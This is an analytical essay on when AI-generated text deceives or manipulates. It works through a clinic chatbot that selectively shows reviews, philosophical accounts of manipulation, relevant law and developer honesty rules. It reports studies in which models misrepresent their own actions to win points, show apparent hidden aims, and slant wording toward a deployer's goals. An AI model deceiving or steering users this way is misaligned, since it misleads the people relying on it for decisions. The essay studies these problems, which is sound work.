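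He has less claim to have meant the closing sentence, because he asked for encouraging endings but never saw this one. If he had given the same instruction to a copywriter, the copywriter would have chosen the words and meant something by them. With a model, there may be nobody who did both. Grice noticed a similar problem with traffic lights. A red light means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that the city corporation meant this each time the light changed. Grice still thought that the meaning depended in some way on somebody's intentions.

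The user can be the communicator too. If an employee asks a model to draft a brochure, reads the draft and prints it, she has adopted its words as her own statement to patients. In the chat, the patient is both the user and the audience. A single reply could therefore contain a suggestion that the manager means and an emphasis that nobody means.

### Deception without intention

Some researchers avoid these questions by defining deception through what a signal does. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) adapts a definition from the study of animal behaviour, where it is often unclear what an animal intends. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a sender's signal and acts on it because it means that something is true, but that thing is false and the sender benefits from the receiver's action.

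For their experiments they needed a definition that was easier to measure, so they counted a model's output as deceptive if it communicated the opposite of a truth available to the model and would help the model follow its instructions if a trusting reader acted on it. They had 18 models play simple games for points, choosing option A or B and sending the other player a message. A model that chose A and wrote that it had chosen B had misrepresented its action. All the models did this in at least some conditions, generally more often when it could win them points.

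Now suppose the clinic's assistant has no instruction to sell anything and shows three good reviews only because raters rewarded answers like that during training. Under the working definition from the games, it has not deceived the patient, because its reply is true and so does not state the opposite of anything, and misleading her does not help it follow an instruction to answer questions.

The broader definition could include the case, but only if we read "mean" and "benefit" generously. The reviews would have to "mean" whatever the patient infers from them, and the assistant would have to "benefit" in the sense that similar answers earned rewards in the past. Biologists reason similarly when they say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds because earlier birds left striped flies alone.

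The fly's stripes count as deceptive because fooling birds made them useful, which suggests that the assistant's answers are deceptive in the same sense only if they were rewarded for misleading raters. Raters might have rewarded the answers for being short, in which case the false impression would be a side effect, or because the answers led them to believe that the clinic was good. Developers could test this by showing some raters all ten reviews before they score the answer. If those raters stopped preferring the three-review version, its success had depended on misleading people, and there would be good reason to call it deceptive even though nobody intended to deceive.

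Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, keep intention in the definition of deception and try to measure it. They gave models puzzles about whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. They inferred a hidden aim if a model did much better when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no", after correcting for any bias toward either word. They inferred that the model knew better if it got a hard puzzle wrong and then answered a simpler part of the same puzzle correctly. They accept that neither result alone proves deception, but treat the two together as strong evidence.

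That seems premature, because a model that assumes a chain exists whenever a puzzle is too hard to work through could produce both results, however the question is worded. The method would also miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, because someone limited to yes or no answers can't do it.

### Why the output does not identify its source

If a clinic's AI assistant always ends on good news, the cause might be its training, its hidden instructions or an adjustment a company makes while the text is generated. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that nobody can identify the cause from the output alone, and calls this the inference attribution problem.

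The proof is short. Suppose that a model is about to begin its closing sentence and gives "The results" a probability of 0.6 and "Recovery" 0.4. A company that wants the good news last would prefer 0.1 and 0.9. It can leave the model untouched and multiply the first probability by 0.1/0.6 and the second by 0.9/0.4, which gives exactly the figures it wants. In general, if the model gives a word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the company wants *q*(*w*), then

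*p*(*w*) × *q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*) = *q*(*w*).

The company can match any pattern of text by repeating the adjustment at each step, as long as the model already gives some probability to every word the company wants to use. Another company could train a model to produce the same probabilities without any adjustment. The two systems would behave identically, so no one could tell them apart from their replies, even with an unlimited number of them.

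This proves only that an adjustment during generation can imitate a differently trained model. Camargo extends the point by analogy to hidden instructions and other influences. The analogy is reasonable, although instructions can't produce every pattern that a direct adjustment can. He does not claim that any major provider secretly slants its text this way. The result also applies only to someone who has only the output. An investigator who could read the clinic's instructions, or run the same model without them, could often narrow down the cause.

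Camargo is concerned with audits, but his argument also matters for responsibility. Imagine three clinics whose assistants give patients the same slanted reply. At the first, the manager asked for the slant. The second bought a model that had learned it from brochures, and nobody there noticed. At the third, a software supplier adjusts the model's probabilities without telling the clinic. Of the three managers, only the first misled patients deliberately, though the supplier at the third clinic may have done so too. A patient who compared the replies could not tell the clinics apart, so she would have no grounds for accusing any particular person of paltering.

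The other clinics may still be responsible for carelessness, whatever the source of the slant, because each chose to put the assistant in front of patients and could have tested what it wrote. Finding the source would not prove that anyone intended the slant. A manager might have written "be encouraging" to comfort frightened patients, and a developer might have trained a model on cheerful answers without realising what those answers left out.

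## When influence becomes manipulation

Whether an assistant can manipulate a patient without anyone at the clinic intending it depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces their choice, but they agree on little else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers connect the two by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood argues that moral criticism should rest on facts about what somebody did, and a definition that already calls manipulation wrong doesn't identify any of those facts.

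### Six accounts

On one common view, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in the 1980s that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". It is hard to decide what counts as bypassing. If deliberation must play no part, hypnosis might qualify but an ordinary guilt trip would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if any non-rational influence counts, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

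Later accounts still define manipulation by its opposition to reason, but they don't require it to bypass the target's reasoning. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons well. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Both accounts have to specify which reasons matter, since a patient may have reason to do one thing given what she knows and another given all the facts.

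Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This definition is meant to explain why people who discover they were manipulated feel "played". They realise that they didn't understand their own motives, whereas someone who gives in to a threat knows why they did so.

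Many philosophers object that some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows Anne Barnhill's example of a father who thinks New York is dangerous. He keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, and she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried and failed to hide their strategy, and so have only attempted manipulation. But the father doesn't need to hide what he is doing, and he gets what he wants.

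Robert Noggle's 1996 account compares manipulation to deception. A deceiver tries to give someone a false belief, and a manipulator tries to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. An emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention falls short if she dwells on something that matters less to her choice. The standards are the ones the manipulator accepts, just as whether someone is lying depends on what he believes to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this as the most significant account centred on the influencer. Noggle's account fits Iago, who gives Othello unwarranted suspicions as well as false beliefs. It fits nagging less well, because a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to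 include the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement.

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators often don't aim at any fault in their target. In one of his examples, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Her voters reason well, but Klenk still counts this as manipulation because she chose the arguments only for their effect. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. This attitude resembles Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, and the account allows for unintentional manipulation. Klenk originally called the attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

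Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effect on the reader. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the relevant public information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in the same conditions. Manipulation in this sense requires neither intention nor concealment, since people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them.

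In the earlier calculation, the three favourable reviews raised the trusting patient's belief that the clinic was good from 0.50 to 0.95, when full information would have lowered it to about 0.003, so the reply is deceptive on this definition. A statement can also be deceptive by moving a belief too far in the right direction. If full information would have brought her to 0.70, moving her from 0.50 to 0.95 would increase her error from 0.20 to 0.25.

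Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine several of these ideas in a definition for AI systems that communicate in text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons:

- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation
- she adopted a faulty mental state
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her for refusing

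The benefit could be a better score on the system's training objective. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation that the objective encourages from random error. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a joke that works by briefly giving the listener a false belief. For safety reasons, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it is good for the person.

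### Five cases

We can compare the accounts by applying them to the same five cases, assuming that the text in each case changes some readers' judgement.

- **Selected reviews:** the clinic's manager tells the assistant to show only the three favourable reviews out of ten.
- **The "but" sentence:** the assistant shows all ten reviews and adds, "Recovery is slow, but the results last," because the clinic has told it to end with whatever brings in the most bookings.
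- **Plain summary:** a charity asks a model for a clear, balanced summary of the procedure. The summary has to start somewhere, and it starts with the benefits.
- **Health message:** a health service invites people to a worthwhile screening test. It writes, truthfully, "Nine out of ten people get the all-clear," because more people came in a trial than when it wrote, "One in ten people need further checks."
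- **Disclosed slant:** the clinic uses the "but" sentence and states clearly on the page that its assistant words its answers to encourage bookings. Readers understand this but don't feel the wording affecting them.

| Account | Selected reviews | "But" sentence | Plain summary | Health message | Disclosed slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (any non-rational influence) | No, she reasons from what she sees | Yes, if the order itself sways her | Yes, if the order itself sways her | Yes, if the wording itself sways people | Yes, if the order itself sways her |
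| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, unless she could easily detect it | No, nobody meant to steer her | Yes, unless people could easily detect it | Unclear |
| Faulty mental state | Yes | Only if the clinic thinks the results don't deserve the emphasis | No | No, if the service thinks the reassurance is justified | Only if the clinic thinks the results don't deserve the emphasis |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the service cared about nothing but attendance | Yes |
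| Semi-ideal conditions | Yes, if it leads to a choice she would reject when informed | Only if it leads to such a choice | Only if it leads to such a choice | No, if informed people would want the test | Only if it leads to such a choice |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if bookings benefit the assistant | Yes, if bookings benefit the assistant and the order bypasses or distorts her judgement | No, unless cheerful summaries earned it better ratings | Yes, if attendance benefits the system and the wording bypasses or distorts judgement | Yes, on the same conditions as the "but" sentence |

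The accounts come closest to agreeing about the selected reviews. The exception is the view that manipulation is non-rational influence, because the patient reasons soundly and the fault lies in what the clinic gave her to reason from. Gorin's and Renzo's versions of that view avoid this problem. The case also shows a limit of the definition from Kenton and colleagues, which they wrote for systems that misbehave without anybody wanting them to. If a manager orders the assistant to hide reviews, the extra bookings may not serve its training objective. The assistant could then fall outside the definition of manipulation, and the definition does not cover the manager.

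The accounts disagree more about the "but" sentence. Suppose the clinic's owner believes that lasting results matter far more than a slow recovery. On Noggle's original account, he isn't manipulating anybody, because he thinks patients should give the results that much attention. On Klenk's account he is, because he chose the ending for its effect on bookings and would have kept it whether or not it helped patients see a reason to book. On Tarsney's account, the owner's beliefs and motives are irrelevant. The sentence is manipulative if it tends to make patients book operations they would have turned down after reading everything and thinking it over.

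Under most of the accounts, the plain summary is not manipulative, because nobody chose the order for its effect. Under Tarsney's definition, however, even an order chosen without that aim is manipulative if it tends to lead readers away from the choice they would endorse when informed. Putting the benefits first might do this to optimistic readers, and putting the risks first might do it to anxious ones. The charity could test both orders and use the one that leaves readers closer to an informed judgement. This standard is useful for improving a text, but it would be odd to accuse the charity of manipulation because it hadn't run the test.

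The health message raises the question of whether it matters that the influence is good for people. In a similar case, a cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulative, but that the benefit may justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if manipulation were wrong only when it harmed its target, manipulating people for their own good could never be even slightly wrong, which most people find implausible.

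Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation always counts against an action, but that other considerations can outweigh it. An interrogator might be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, though it would still be better to find out another way. The health service could similarly try printing both figures in its invitation. If almost as many people came, it would have little reason to keep showing only one.

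The disclosed slant is the hardest case for the hidden-influence account because the influence is only partly hidden. Readers know the clinic's purpose but can't tell how the wording is affecting them.

Some philosophers respond to disagreements like these by giving up on a strict definition. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen holds that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also doubt that there is always a bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example. If the clinic showed three favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, patients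 would be less misled, but it would be hard to say whether the clinic had stopped manipulating them.

Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. The complaint about the selected reviews is that the clinic withheld evidence the patient had asked for. The complaint about the "but" sentence is that the clinic chose an emphasis to increase sales and presented it as part of an answer to her question.

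### Is literal truth a defence?

The manager might defend the "but" sentence by pointing out that it is true. The argument against that defence runs as follows.

1. The wording changes what readers believe.
2. The change does not track the evidence.
3. The clinic or its system selected the wording because it has this effect.
4. Readers could not readily detect the effect or correct for it.
5. So the influence is manipulative.

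To avoid the conclusion, the manager has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion does not follow. Pointing out that the sentence is accurate does neither, because no premise, and no definition in the table, depends on a sentence being false.

He could first ask for evidence that the wording changes anyone's beliefs. Selecting facts can, as the experiments on paltering showed, but nobody has measured the effect of swapping the two halves of a sentence joined by "but". Even a proven average effect would not show that the wording had changed this patient's mind. This is a strong objection to the claim that the clinic succeeded in manipulating her. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the clinic tried to, and on Noggle's original account the attempt is what makes an action manipulative.

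The manager could also argue that the change does track the evidence, since a writer's emphasis can reveal what the writer knows. But the patient learns nothing from this emphasis if the clinic would have used it whatever the facts were. Literal truth gives the patient some protection, since an honest clinic could not write that the results last if they never did. However, it could still end by describing the results whether the procedure worked for nine patients in ten or only three.

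A further objection is that the wording might make a patient's judgement more accurate, for example if she was too frightened of the recovery. But that would be luck, because the same wording would also have encouraged a patient who was already too hopeful. Tarsney would count the result in the clinic's favour if it brought her closer to the choice she would endorse when informed. Gorin would ask whether the clinic's method was responsive to her reasons, which it was not.

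The most common objection to the premise about selection is that writers have to select. A surgeon must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, having to choose some order doesn't justify choosing one to exploit the reader. That necessity does excuse the charity, which did not choose its order for the effect.

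The premise also needs to be more precise, because a good teacher selects examples for their effect on what students believe. But she would drop an example if it convinced students without helping them understand. The premise should therefore be that the clinic selected the wording for its effect, regardless of whether it helped readers see the evidence. This doesn't require a model to have intentions, since training can select a wording by rewarding whatever sways people. It also doesn't make everyone with something to sell a manipulator. Klenk says that a marketer can put up a poster of a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anybody, even if he doesn't care about the goals of everyone who reads it.

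The premise about detection is weak for the "but" sentence, because the patient can see every word. She could reverse the halves herself or ask the assistant for the case against surgery. The test Susser and colleagues use is whether she could easily become aware of the influence if she tried, and a careful reader might. By contrast, she could not detect the seven missing reviews by rereading the three she has. Even a reader who detects an influence may fail to correct for it, as the failed warnings about biased writing assistants suggest.

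Finally, the manager could accept all four premises but deny that they amount to manipulation. He might point out that some manipulation is open, like the father's guilt trip, so being hard to detect can't be what makes an influence manipulative. This doesn't refute the argument, because the four premises only need to be enough together, and not all manipulation has to meet them. But the example does show that an influence can be manipulative even when it is easy to detect.

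Harmless cases that meet all four premises are a more serious problem. A nurse talks cheerfully while preparing an injection so that patients expect it to hurt less. Her tone changes what they believe, she would use it however painful the injection was, and few patients notice its effect. Cohen counts many influences that ease social awkwardness as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. Anyone who uses "manipulation" only for wrongful or defective influence needs another premise to exclude the nurse. A plausible one is that the reader is relying on the writer for information to make a decision, and that the writer knows or should know this. This premise applies to the clinic but not to the nurse, whose patients have already decided to have the injection.

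With that addition, the argument succeeds against the selected reviews. It succeeds against the "but" sentence only if the order has an effect and readers can't correct for it, and nobody has yet shown either.

### Should AI text meet a stricter standard?

Tarsney proposes his definitions as a standard for AI-generated text, and accepts that it is stricter than the standard people usually apply to each other. People tolerate a good deal of mild deception, such as a car manufacturer advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Such deception does limited harm among humans because people expect it and allow for it, and because persuaders are seldom much cleverer than their audience.

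Tarsney thinks AI could remove these limits. A model can tailor messages to millions of people at once, and future models may persuade better than any human without stating anything false. People may also come to trust their assistants completely. He says he relies so heavily on navigation apps that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants.

Tarsney thinks a rule against false statements would not be enough. Owain Evans and colleagues suggested in 2021 that if AI systems avoided negligent falsehoods, users could protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would call the last answer misleading. Tarsney replies that people reading an advertisement often can't ask questions, that a capable system might discourage the right ones, and that unwary users won't think of them. The clinic's patient could ask, but she has no reason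 to suspect that anything is missing.

One objection is that these reasons concern reach and trust rather than AI. A brochure by a human copywriter may mislead more patients than a chatbot that few people use, and a patient may trust her surgeon more than either. Tarsney cites some reasons that Evans and colleagues give for singling out AI. AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards more consistently than people, protecting an AI's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's, and checking AI text could take far fewer resources. But people also use AI text as their own. If an employee adopts a model's draft as the clinic's brochure, it seems arbitrary to hold her to a stricter standard than if she had written the same words herself.

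It's also uncertain how much AI will add to existing persuasion. Jones and Bergen say that models may be no more persuasive than the best human messages, or that AI content on opposite sides may cancel out. Tarsney answers that one political party might gain an advantage by getting a better system a few months before its rivals. Opposing messages are even less likely to cancel out in a private conversation with the clinic's assistant, where nobody is arguing the other side.

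*Artificial Influence* (2023) questions whether AI would be easier to regulate than people, on the grounds that humans have had thousands of years to learn how to cooperate and deal with one another's worst flaws. This argument challenges the idea that higher standards would be easy to achieve, but it doesn't show that they would be undesirable.

Compliance would also be hard to measure. Tarsney estimates that properly testing a single model against informed human judgement would take thousands of hours of work. He proposes two substitutes for this testing. "Defensive systems" would be AI models that check other models' text and add missing context, such as the fact that the clinic has seven more reviews. "Extreme transparency" would require anyone publishing AI text to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. Both would help with the selected reviews, and disclosing the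 prompt would reveal the instruction behind the "but" sentence. It's less clear what context a defensive system could add to that sentence, since no fact is missing from it.

The standard can also give strange results, because semi-ideal conditions guarantee information and time but not good reasoning. Suppose a reader would reject sound evidence that a vaccine is safe, even after seeing all of it. A true statement that convinced her the vaccine was safe would count as deceptive, because it would move her away from the belief she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney uses the reader's own judgement because he doesn't want developers or regulators to optimise AI for the beliefs they prefer. That is a good reason to prefer his standard to one based on official views, but his standard sometimes counts correcting a reader's mistake as deception.

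The case for strictness is therefore strongest when people rely on a system for advice, and it would apply to a human adviser in that position. Judging a text by its effects is a sensible way to test such a system before releasing it. But whether someone deserves to be accused of manipulation depends partly on intent. The clinic deserves the accusation more if it chose the wording to increase sales than if it did not know what effect the wording would have.

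### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A simpler test is to ask whether an influence would still work if the reader knew about it. The rationale, from Susser and colleagues, is that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take this into account when they decide. Some AI companies use a version of the test in rules for their models. The test correctly identifies the selected reviews as manipulative, since they would lose most of their force if the clinic admitted to hiding seven others. A poster listing a medicine's real benefits would still persuade readers who knew that the company wanted to sell it.

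But some manipulative influences work even when the target knows their purpose. Klenk discusses an example from Gorin in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. She eventually relapses and does her job badly. Knowing his purpose does not protect her, because he is exploiting her craving.

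The disclosed slant raises a milder form of the same problem. People still changed their minds after being warned, both in *Just the Facts* and in the writing-assistant experiments. In *Just the Facts*, this was probably because the AI gave them good evidence, while in the writing-assistant experiments, it was perhaps because they couldn't tell how far the suggestions had moved them. If an effect persists after a warning, that alone doesn't show whether people are responding to good reasons or failing to correct for a bias.

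Some harmless influences also fail the test. A surprise party depends on secrecy, and knowing about a plot twist in advance spoils it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some entertainment might not count as manipulative if the system makes clear that it is entertainment. People can agree to be fooled without knowing how it will happen.

A better test may be whether the reader would accept being influenced in that way if she knew what the writer had done. This resembles Tarsney's standard, but it concerns the method as well as the outcome. A patient might be glad she had the operation and still object to how the clinic got her to book it. People invited for screening might not mind that the health service chose its most effective wording, because they share its aim, but the recovering alcoholic would certainly mind.

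The answer also depends on how much the writer discloses. "Our assistant is here to encourage you" could describe ordinary kindness, and a patient might accept it without learning anything about the wording. A full disclosure would identify the cue, its effect and its purpose, such as "We end on the results because more people book when we do." The clinic could show former patients this disclosure, both versions of the sentence and the booking figures for each, and ask whether they mind.

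## Laws, company rules and audits that look past literal truth

Philosophers can leave the definition of manipulation open, but courts, regulators and AI companies have to decide particular cases. Some of their rules require only literal truth and others require much more, largely because the rules serve different purposes.

### A misleading answer that was not perjury

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was the witness who told a lawyer that "the company" had once had an account in Zurich. The 1966 hearing was meant to trace his company's assets for its creditors. Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written cheques on it for more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury and an appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

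Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the opinion, accepted that in casual conversation people might reasonably take Bronston's answer as a denial that he had ever had a personal bank account. He explained that a questioner assumes competent witnesses don't give irrelevant answers, and so looks for an unstated denial that would make the answer relevant. Grice, whose lecture on the subject appeared in print two years later, would have called that denial an implicature.

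The perjury statute, however, punishes a witness who "states" something he does not believe, not one who only implies it. Burger also gave practical reasons for reading it narrowly. A lawyer who asks about a man and gets an answer about his company should notice, and one more question would have exposed the account. Honest witnesses under pressure also give answers that don't address the question, and people might be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what they seemed to imply.

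The Bronston ruling does not protect every misleading understatement. The trial judge had compared Bronston to someone who entered a store 50 times but said "five" when asked how many times he had gone in. Burger doubted that "five" would be technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. The Court overturned Bronston's conviction because he visibly answered a different question, which gave the lawyer a warning. The clinic's three favourable reviews give no such warning, because they look like a direct answer to what the patient asked.

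The opinion also distinguishes perjury from fraud. A fraudster chooses and arranges the true statements that mislead his victim, whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what information is presented. The patient is closer to the fraud victim, because the assistant decides what she sees and nobody cross-examines it for her.

### Consumer law and the overall impression

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices, judges an advertisement by the net impression that the whole of it leaves on consumers, including the way its phrases are placed together. Under a policy statement the agency sent to Congress (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show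 that anyone was deceived. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

Sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. A bakery can advertise "Danish pastry" even if a few people think it comes from Denmark, and a seller can leave out useful information if the omission doesn't make the rest misleading. But the FTC considers the seller's audience, so it would judge an advertisement aimed at dying patients by its effect on an ordinary dying patient. It treats claims that significantly involve health as material, and warns that fine print may not correct a misleading message.

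By this standard, the clinic's three reviews are probably deceptive. In a similar case in 2022, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had kept reviews with fewer than four stars off its website.

Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", provided that it is likely to deceive the average consumer and cause a purchasing decision he would not otherwise have made. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as a product's benefits, risks or expected results. A 2019 amendment also bans traders from misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote their products. Its preamble gives the example of publishing positive reviews and deleting negative ones.

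These rules protect people who make decisions using information the seller has chosen. A shopper can't be expected to question a brochure as a lawyer questions a witness, so the law puts the burden on the seller. Perjury can also carry up to five years in prison, which is a reason to define it more narrowly than misleading advertising.

Neither consumer rule clearly covers "Recovery is slow, but the results last" when the patient can see all ten reviews. A regulator would have to identify a false belief that the sentence is likely to produce. This is easy if the results last for only three patients in ten, because an ordinary reader will take the sentence to describe what she can expect. If the results last for nearly everyone, the sentence affects only how much weight she gives to a true fact, which is hard to call a false belief.

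### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly, but its ban is narrower than consumer law. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system if it meets all these conditions:

1. **Technique:** it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Impaired decision:** the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
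3. **Significant harm:** this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding (Pingen, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but they indicate how authorities are likely to interpret each condition.

The patient can see every word of the clinic's text, so none of it is subliminal. The selected reviews fit "deceptive" better, because the guidelines include misleading as well as false information. The guidelines also apply "purposefully" to systems that have learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from human ratings, although the word seems to require that somebody planned the manipulation. This matters because nobody can tell from a reply alone whether its slant came from an instruction or from training. The "but" sentence is a weaker case, because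 a cheerful last line is ordinary advertising. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with the law.

The wording of the second condition comes from the consumer directive, which defines material distortion in almost the same terms. The missing reviews clearly impaired the patient's ability to decide, since she had asked for that information. It is harder to show that she would have decided differently, because she might have wanted the operation anyway. An authority could compare how many patients booked after seeing three reviews and after seeing all ten. It would need a similar comparison of wordings for the "but" sentence, which only the clinic is likely to have. The clinic's instruction to use whatever ending brings in the most bookings would help to prove its aim, but not that the ending changed anyone's decision.

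Harm would probably be the hardest condition to prove. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its assessment depends on how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. An unnecessary operation with serious complications could qualify, while a disappointing treatment that did no damage and cost little probably would not. The harm must also result from the distorted decision. Well-informed patients suffer complications too, so a bad outcome does not show that the reviews caused it. The clinic need not have intended the harm.

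The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Since that August, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small business). No published decision seems to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot's wording yet. A European patient who complained about the reviews would have a better chance under the consumer directive, which does not require significant harm.

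### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both cover more than whether statements are literally true. The constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026 says its Claude models should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people they deal with. This includes "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". The constitution also has Claude apply the disclosure test to itself. If Claude is "influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong.

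The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec state that, by default, models should not mislead users by making false statements or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". Another rule forbids a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

The companies' rules are worded differently in ways that affect the clinic. Anthropic's rule explicitly mentions true statements and framing. OpenAI's honesty rule covers the selected reviews as a form of withholding, but a reply that includes every fact in a slanted order withholds nothing. OpenAI's other rule mentions emphasis, but it concerns the model's own agenda, not the clinic's.

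Anthropic and OpenAI both let the business that deploys a model shape its answers. Anthropic's operators can give Claude a different name and personality, limit it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions. They can't turn it against the user's interests, and it should still tell users what it can't help with. So a clinic could have Claude refuse to discuss reviews, which would prompt the patient to look elsewhere, but could not have it pass off three favourable reviews as a fair answer. OpenAI treats honesty towards the user as a default that a developer can explicitly override, within the limits of higher-ranking rules and usage policies that forbid fraud and scams. This seems to leave a clinic somewhat more room than Anthropic's rules do.

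A clinic could probably get an assistant to write its "but" sentence under either document, because a request to be encouraging looks innocent. The test of whether the model would be uncomfortable disclosing its purpose can draw only on the information available to the model. If the clinic asks it to end on the benefits and doesn't mention bookings, the model has no hidden purpose to disclose.

These documents also describe intended rather than actual model behaviour. In JANUS, every model configuration, including OpenAI's, shifted its wording in the institution's favour when the instructions included a goal.

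### Measuring the gap between impression and evidence

An auditor checking whether a model follows such rules has to test for misleading truths, but few existing tests do. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, 18% tested whether a model leaves out relevant information. Only three touched on misleading framing or implicature, and only as part of something else, such as a misdirection category in a social deduction game. Fabrication is easier to test for because an auditor can compare a statement with the facts. She must specify what the model should have said to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for misleading implicature.

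Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, has annotators write down the interpretation that readers are likely to form of each message and the one that the evidence warrants. The message is misleading to the extent that the two differ, whether or not its statements are true. For example, one social media post gave accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers were likely to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it, but the evidence did not support this because the pandemic and temporary relief programmes had also affected the figures.

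For the clinic's three reviews, the likely interpretation is that most patients were pleased, while the warranted one is that three in ten were. The "but" sentence is harder to score. Its likely interpretation is that the operation is worth the slow recovery, and whether that is warranted depends partly on how much a particular patient would mind the recovery being slow.

Yi applied the method to 2,216 public claims that fact-checkers had investigated, mostly from politicians and social media. The most common way of misleading was to encourage a conclusion that the evidence did not support (25% of the misleading messages), followed by exaggeration (23%) and omission or selective presentation (18%). Fabrication accounted for 16%. These figures don't show how many messages were literally true, since a message that omits something can also contain a false statement.

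Five recent language models then tried to reproduce the annotations from the claim and a short description of its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence. They predicted the likely interpretation well, with between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matching the annotation in meaning. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled. The best model scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score requires both finding the right cases and avoiding false alarms.

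The models also had trouble recognising honest messages. Four of the five scored below 0.2 on this, and the best scored 0.39. This is partly because only 63 of the claims in the dataset were not misleading, so a system that called everything misleading would be right about 97% of the time. An auditor of ordinary chatbot replies, most of which may be fine, could not rely on such a system.

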